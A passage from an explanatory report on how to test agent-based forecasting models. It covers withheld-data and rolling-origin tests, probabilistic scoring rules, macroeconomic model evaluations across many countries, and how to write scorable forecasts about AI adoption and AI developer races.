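| Response to a policy change | Fit the years before a subsidy, then predict its effect | Something else changed at the same time |
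| A forecast registered before the event | Publish next year's forecast this year | Luck, if there are only a few forecasts |

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) tried the first two tests on a model of a national economy. The model starts from a single table of what each industry buys from the others. About 2,000 simulated workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms close when they run out of money. Jaraiz did not tune firm sizes but reports that they match European Commission data.

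Jaraiz then ran the same rules on tables from 37 countries. The simulation settled down in 33 of them, which tests the program but not its forecasts. For four countries, Jaraiz compared nine years of growth forecasts with the real figures. The forecasts were fairly accurate for Austria and Sweden but too high by an average of 3.7 percentage points for Germany and 2.8 for France, errors that a test on Austria alone would have missed.

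Withholding a later period is a harder test because the model has to extrapolate. The San Diego solar model passed a test of this kind. But modellers usually know what happened in the years they withhold. Hommes and Poledna (2026) applied an agent-based model of the euro area to the Great Recession, the sovereign debt crisis and the COVID-19 recession in *Forecasting economic crises*, and report that it predicts the start of the Great Recession. Even if the model used no data from after the forecast date, they built it knowing how that crisis had unfolded. This resembles training-data leakage in language models, except that the information comes through the modellers' memory.

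A policy change, such as a new subsidy, tests whether a model represents causes correctly. The test works best if some similar firms don't get the subsidy, because the modeller can compare the two groups. Without such a group, the result depends heavily on how the modeller translates the policy into the model. Jaraiz simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in Austria and got a 4.6% fall in GDP in the first year, against a real fall of 6.6%. That is a reasonable match, but a modeller who already knows the real figure can choose the size of the simulated shock to fit it.

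Registering a forecast rules out hindsight. It also stops modellers from trying many versions and reporting the best. If each of 20 useless versions has an independent 5% chance of passing a test on the same withheld year, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The order in the table is only a rough guide, because a registered forecast that AI adoption will be slightly higher next month is an easier test than predicting an unusual policy's effect in withheld data.

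### Moving the starting point

A single withheld period gives a single result, which may depend on when the period began. A rolling-origin test produces more results from the same record:

1. Fit the model to the data up to some date, called the origin.
2. Forecast the next few periods.
3. Move the origin forward by one period, refit the model and forecast again.
4. Average the errors separately for each distance ahead.

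The US Census Bureau's broader AI question has 24 readings. If a modeller needs 12 to fit the model and forecasts six readings ahead, there are seven possible forecast origins, from the 12th reading to the 18th. The seven tests are far from independent because six of the forecasts cover the 18th reading, and only the first and last forecasts have no readings in common.

The errors mean little without a baseline forecast, a simple rule that the model has to beat. For example, in the Census figures, the share of firms using AI was 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 19.8% after 22 weeks. Suppose a modeller had used only these two readings to forecast the share another 24 weeks later, when it was 24.6%. The third rule below is the small adoption model from the start of this report with p set to zero, so that firms only copy each other.

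| Rule | Forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.8% | 4.8 |
| Straight line | 22.5% | 2.1 |
| Copying model | 22.8% | 1.8 |

A common measure of improvement is

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error).

The copying model has a skill score of 0.63 against a no-change forecast but only 0.14 against a straight-line forecast. The 0.3-point difference between the copying and straight-line forecasts is also smaller than the survey's sampling error. Reporting only the first comparison would make imitation look much better supported than it is.

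Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether one forecaster beats another by more than luck. For each forecast date t, they calculate

d_t = (baseline's error)² − (model's error)²

and test whether the average of d_t differs from zero. The test has to allow for overlapping forecasts, because one surprise can affect several values of d_t in a row.

### Scoring a whole distribution

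Averaging an agent-based model's runs into one forecast discards what they imply about uncertainty. The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities for events that either happen or don't. It is the average of

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

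Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

For a quantity such as the share of adopters, the equivalent is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the quantity is x or less, and y the observed value. Then

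CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if y is x or less and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold x. With simulated runs, it is easier to calculate as

CRPS = (average distance from a run to y) − ½ × (average distance between two runs).

The second average covers all pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so researchers can compare a model's distribution directly with a simple baseline.

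Here are four forecasts for a share that turns out to be 24.6%. Each consists of four runs with an average of 23%.

| Forecast | Runs (%) | Median error of a run | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 23, 23, 23, 23 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| Narrow | 22.5, 23, 23, 23.5 | 1.6 | 1.41 |
| Wide | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Very wide | 8, 18, 28, 38 | 10.0 | 3.75 |

An error measure based on the average of the runs would rate all four forecasts equally. The CRPS favours the wide forecast, whose runs include values near 24.6%, and penalises the very wide one because its runs are too spread out. The median error of a run ranks the single number and the narrow forecast ahead of the wide one. That measure can reward a model for leaving out uncertainty, which matters for the largest test of agent-based forecasting so far.

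### Austria, then 38 countries

The best evidence that agent-based models can forecast comes from macroeconomics. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated the Austrian economy with millions of households and firms in 64 industries. They took the parameters from official statistics or calculated them from accounting rules, and estimated only those for outside influences such as exports. At the start of each forecast, the model reproduced Austria's actual GDP and the size of each industry.

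Poledna and colleagues compared their model's forecasts with those of three other kinds of model. An autoregression, or AR(1), predicts each quarter's value of a series from the previous quarter's value. A vector autoregression (VAR) does this for several series together. A DSGE model, a standard tool at central banks, assumes that households and firms plan ahead and that markets balance. Poledna and colleagues concluded that their model could compete with the VAR and DSGE models. In an earlier working paper, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2020), Poledna, Miess and Hommes had also claimed that it significantly outperformed both in the long run, but the published abstract does not repeat this.

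In one of the three exercises, the models received the paths of exports, imports and government consumption as inputs. This is a fair way to compare how they represent the rest of the economy, but a real forecaster would not have had this information.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* extends the approach to 38 countries, with a housing market, more varied households and seven calibrated parameters. It compares forecasts from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. The table shows how much lower each model's median error was than an AR(1)'s when forecasting one year ahead. Negative numbers mean the AR(1) did better.

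| Series | Austrian model, applied to 38 countries | New calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | −9% | 43% |
| Inflation | 2% | 50% |
| Household consumption | −19% | 38% |
| Government consumption | −1% | 59% |
| Investment | 28% | 57% |

The Austrian model clearly beat the AR(1) only on investment. The calibrated version did much better on every series, and its advantage on GDP at three years was 62%. It also beat the Austrian model overall in 33 of the 38 countries. However, in an example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, none of the models predicted investment well.

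The size of these gains is open to doubt for three reasons. The 38-country study measures the error of each simulated run separately and takes the median. As in the example with four forecasts, this can favour a model whose runs are too similar to each other. A median also gives little weight to the occasional very bad forecast, which is often the one that matters most. Finally, the seven parameters were chosen for their strong effect on forecasting performance, and if the test years influenced that choice, they were not fully held out.

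The study also reports Bayes factors, which compare how probable the real data were under each model before any fitting. About 65% of them favoured the new model over the Austrian one, a much weaker result than the rough halving of errors. Too little spread between runs could explain the difference, since it makes surprising data very improbable. So could the broad prior on the new model's parameters, which gives weight to many poor values.

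### Later tests and a surprising result about agents

Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) built *BeforeIT.jl*, free software that automatically repeats such tests for many EU countries. Their example uses a variant of the Austrian model in which growth rates follow AR(1) rules. They forecast the next four quarters from every quarter between 2010 and 2019 and compared the results with forecasts from an AR baseline. The agent-based model was more accurate on investment in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but the baseline was often more accurate on GDP and inflation.

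This broadly agrees with the results for the Austrian model in the 38-country study. Both suggest that the model contains useful information about investment, perhaps because it tracks firms' capital and sales, but adds little to a simple forecast of GDP.

Some of the wins will be luck. With 25 countries and five series, about 12 of the 125 comparisons would be significant at the 10% level even if the two methods were equally good everywhere. The software also downloads a later snapshot of official data, so a forecast dated 2012 may start from revised figures that are more accurate than those available in 2012.

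Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, replicated the Austrian model and adapted it to Italy. Its accuracy was comparable to that of basic econometric models, and it generally forecast better two to three years ahead. They also found that increasing the number of agents for Austria, from one per 100,000 real ones to a full-size population, made no difference to accuracy.

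Di Domenico and colleagues suggest that the agents are too alike and too well coordinated for their number to matter. Each firm plans to produce last quarter's demand multiplied by one plus expected growth, and all firms get expected growth from the same AR(1) model fitted to total output. The agent-based model therefore contains something very close to the baseline it is compared with. They conclude that it works mainly as a conventional statistical model of the economy, and that detailed data on firms and industries add little to it.

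Calibration in the 38-country study supported the same conclusion. Three of the seven parameters were on/off switches that controlled whether firms used their own growth forecasts, demand and costs when setting production and prices. The version that forecast best had all three switched off in every country.

These results matter for models of AI races, which simulate developers individually mainly to capture how they differ and interact. The macroeconomic record shows that an agent-based model can forecast well, but it is weak evidence that interactions between the agents made the forecasts accurate.

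By contrast, Jaraiz's model has no AR(1) expectations. For Austria, its average error over nine years was 1.22 percentage points of GDP growth. Jaraiz emphasises the average error of 0.42 points in five "non-crisis" years, slightly lower than a leading Austrian institute's 0.48. The average error in the other four years must have been about 2.2 points. Nobody knows in advance which years will be normal, so the nine-year figure is fairer. Jaraiz also excludes runs that end in mass bankruptcy or runaway inflation, so the model cannot forecast such a collapse. Each forecast also starts from a finished table for the previous year, which statisticians would not yet have completed when a real forecast was made.

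### What the economic models had to work with

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona classify agent-based models by whether data on individual agents set the starting point and whether the output follows a real time series. The Austrian model meets both criteria, while the standard AI race game meets neither because its simulated developers start with assumed strategies and its output is a long-run average.

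The 38-country study calibrated its model on quarterly figures from 1990 to early 2013, about 93 quarters for each country. It then tested the model from 20 starting quarters in each country, for 760 tests in total. The tests overlap and share international shocks, but they provide far more evidence than one race between a handful of AI developers.

Economic models also benefit from accounting identities. One firm's sale is another's purchase, and total spending must equal total income, so many combinations of behaviour are impossible. Meligrana and colleagues check these identities automatically after every simulated quarter. No similar identity links a developer's precautions to its speed, so a race model can halve the cost of safety work or double the advantage of skipping it without failing any such check.

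Modellers have better data for AI adoption than for AI races. Official statistics give the number of firms by industry and size, and the Census survey provides a time series of adoption to compare with the model's output. A modeller could start the simulation with the right number of adopters in each industry and size group, which would be a step towards what Poledna and colleagues did for Austria.

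### Testing when there is no series to withhold

A race modeller may not have a data series long enough to split into a fitting period and a test period. One alternative is to compare the model with several different patterns at once, which ecologists call pattern-oriented modelling. *An empirical validation protocol for large-scale agent-based models* (Barde and van der Hoog, 2017) describes a scale by Epstein and Axtell that helps modellers choose the patterns. A model at the lowest level is a caricature of reality. Models at the next two levels match the overall pattern, first qualitatively and then quantitatively, and a model at the highest level also matches data on individual agents.

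Testing a model against several patterns helps because a wrong model may easily match one but is less likely to match them all. A wrong model with a 50% chance of matching each of five unrelated patterns would match all five only about 3% of the time. Real patterns are usually related, though, and modellers tend to pick the ones they expect to match. Listing the patterns before running the model would reduce that selection bias.

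The most useful patterns are those that rival explanations predict differently. AI adoption could follow the same S-curve whether firms copy their business partners, software suppliers add AI to their products, or prices fall. Adding a second national adoption curve to the test would not separate these explanations, but data on which firms adopt and when could. If firms copy partners, adoption should spread along business ties with a delay. If suppliers add AI to their products, customers of the same supplier should start in the same week, whether or not they know each other. If prices matter most, firms with the most to gain should start first.

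Fagiolo and colleagues give another reason why several mechanisms can pass the same test. Some broad patterns, such as the usual mix of large and small firms, describe only a long-run distribution and contain no information about the process that produced it. A failed test can also be hard to interpret, because a model combines many assumptions. If simulated developers copy each other too quickly, the copying rule may be wrong, or the modeller may have chosen the wrong network or round length.

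When there is a series but no obvious pattern to look for, a divergence measure can compare the real and simulated series as a whole. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × log₂(p/q),

where p is the real probability of each outcome and q the model's. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose that after one monthly rise in adoption, another rise follows 80% of the time. A model that puts this at 75% has a divergence of 0.01, and one that puts it at 50% has a divergence of 0.28.

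Barde and van der Hoog used a method based on this idea to score a large model of the economy. An algorithm estimates from the simulated series how probable each movement is given the previous ones, then scores the real series by how probable its movements were under those estimates. They tried 513 combinations of values for eight parameters, with 1,000 runs each. This took about 128,000 hours of processor time, or almost 15 years on a single core. They kept every combination that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best.

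The method can be used without knowing how the model works, but this is also its main limitation, because two mechanisms that produce the same sequences get the same score. Barde and van der Hoog acknowledge this and mention the alternative of comparing the causes in the model with those in the data, but methods for doing so were an open problem when they wrote. They also compared all the combinations with the same real data they used to pick the best ones, so the score measures fit rather than forecasting ability.

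Sensitivity analysis requires no real series. The modeller varies the parameters and records which conclusions still hold. Changing one parameter at a time can be misleading. In the race game with a setback probability of 0.6, the short race is in the conflict zone for every speed advantage from 1.2 to 2, so the speed advantage appears not to matter. But at a setback probability of 0.4, as calculated earlier, the game's conclusion changes once the speed advantage passes 1.67, and at 0.75, developers play Safe without regulation if the speed advantage is below 1.33. The modeller therefore has to vary both parameters together.

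If a conclusion holds across all plausible parameter values, nobody needs to measure the parameters precisely. The conclusion could still be false, because every version of the model shares the same rules. For example, all versions of the basic race game assume a prize for finishing first, and varying the prize's size does not test that assumption.

### When actors change their rules

Even a model that passes tests on past data can fail if people start to behave differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adapt to the new policy. AI developers change their rules quickly. For example, a model fitted to Anthropic's first promise to pause development would have had the wrong rule for the company about a year later.

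One response is to model the adaptation. Agents in the Austrian model re-estimate their growth forecasts every quarter as new data arrive, and Meligrana and colleagues include a variant in which the central bank also re-estimates its interest-rate rule. This helps with gradual change, but the agents' learning rule is itself fixed, and it would not have predicted that Anthropic was about to rewrite its framework.

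It also helps to base forecasts on things that actors can't easily change. A developer can abandon a promise in a day, but building a data centre takes much longer, so a forecast that depends mainly on chip supply is likely to last longer than one that depends on how developers respond to each other's announcements. Rolling-origin tests can show when a rule has stopped working, because the errors grow, but only after some forecasts have failed.

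A separate objection is that people may react to the forecast itself. This hardly matters for a forecast of adoption by millions of firms, most of which will never see it. It matters more for a race between a few developers, since they and their regulators may all read the same report.

Sometimes a forecaster can allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a developer has a 70% chance of skipping an important safety test if no forecast is published, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast draw enough scrutiny to lower that chance by 5 points. A forecast of 70% would be wrong, because publishing it would lower the chance to 35%. The forecaster could instead publish 47%, which would lower the chance to about 47% and so be accurate.

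Sometimes no published forecast can be correct, because publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose a regulator intervenes only if the published probability is at least 50%, and the developer skips the test 80% of the time without intervention and 20% of the time with it. Any forecast of 50% or more then makes the true probability 20%, and any lower forecast makes it 80%. The forecaster can instead publish both conditional forecasts, and others can later score the one whose condition came true. If the forecaster publishes only the 80% and the regulator then prevents the event, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, even though the warning worked.

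The forecaster could also keep the forecast sealed until the outcome is known. This prevents people from reacting to the forecast and still allows scoring, but it also means nobody can use the forecast to make decisions. Sealing seems reasonable for testing a new model, and conditional forecasts seem better for advising a government.

### Writing an AI forecast that others can score

The long-run shares from the standard race game have no date, so a modeller can't score them without first specifying how long a round lasts and which public events count as Safe or Unsafe.

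A forecast that includes a date can still be hard to test. Meligrana and colleagues cite a 2020 policy brief, based on the Austrian model, whose title states that Austria's recovery from COVID-19 "can take up to three years". Any recovery within three years is consistent with that title, and a longer one might be too, because the title says only "can". A forecast that gave a 60% chance of recovery by a given quarter would have been easy to score.

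For AI adoption, a modeller could register a probability distribution for the share of US firms that answer yes in the first Census survey of October 2027. The entry should state how to treat "do not know" answers and what happens if the Census Bureau changes the question again. It should also include the exact version of the model and the baseline forecasts, so that nobody can choose a weaker baseline later.

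The ceilings that fit the Census record give forecasts between 32% and 35% for that month. A modeller who registered this range as a 90% interval would probably be overconfident, because it leaves out sampling error, changes in wording and the possibility that adoption doesn't follow a logistic curve.

Most forecasts about races would concern events, such as whether a particular developer will publish an outside evaluation by a given date. Showing skill at forecasting events requires many of them. Suppose a modeller gives each event a probability of 70%, and 70% is correct. The modeller would need about 165 independent events to have an 80% chance of showing, with a standard test, that these forecasts beat always saying 50%. Five developers don't produce that many in a year, and a single incident or law can decide several at once. With an adoption model, the modeller can collect results faster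 by forecasting each industry and size of firm separately, although a recession would still affect most of them together.
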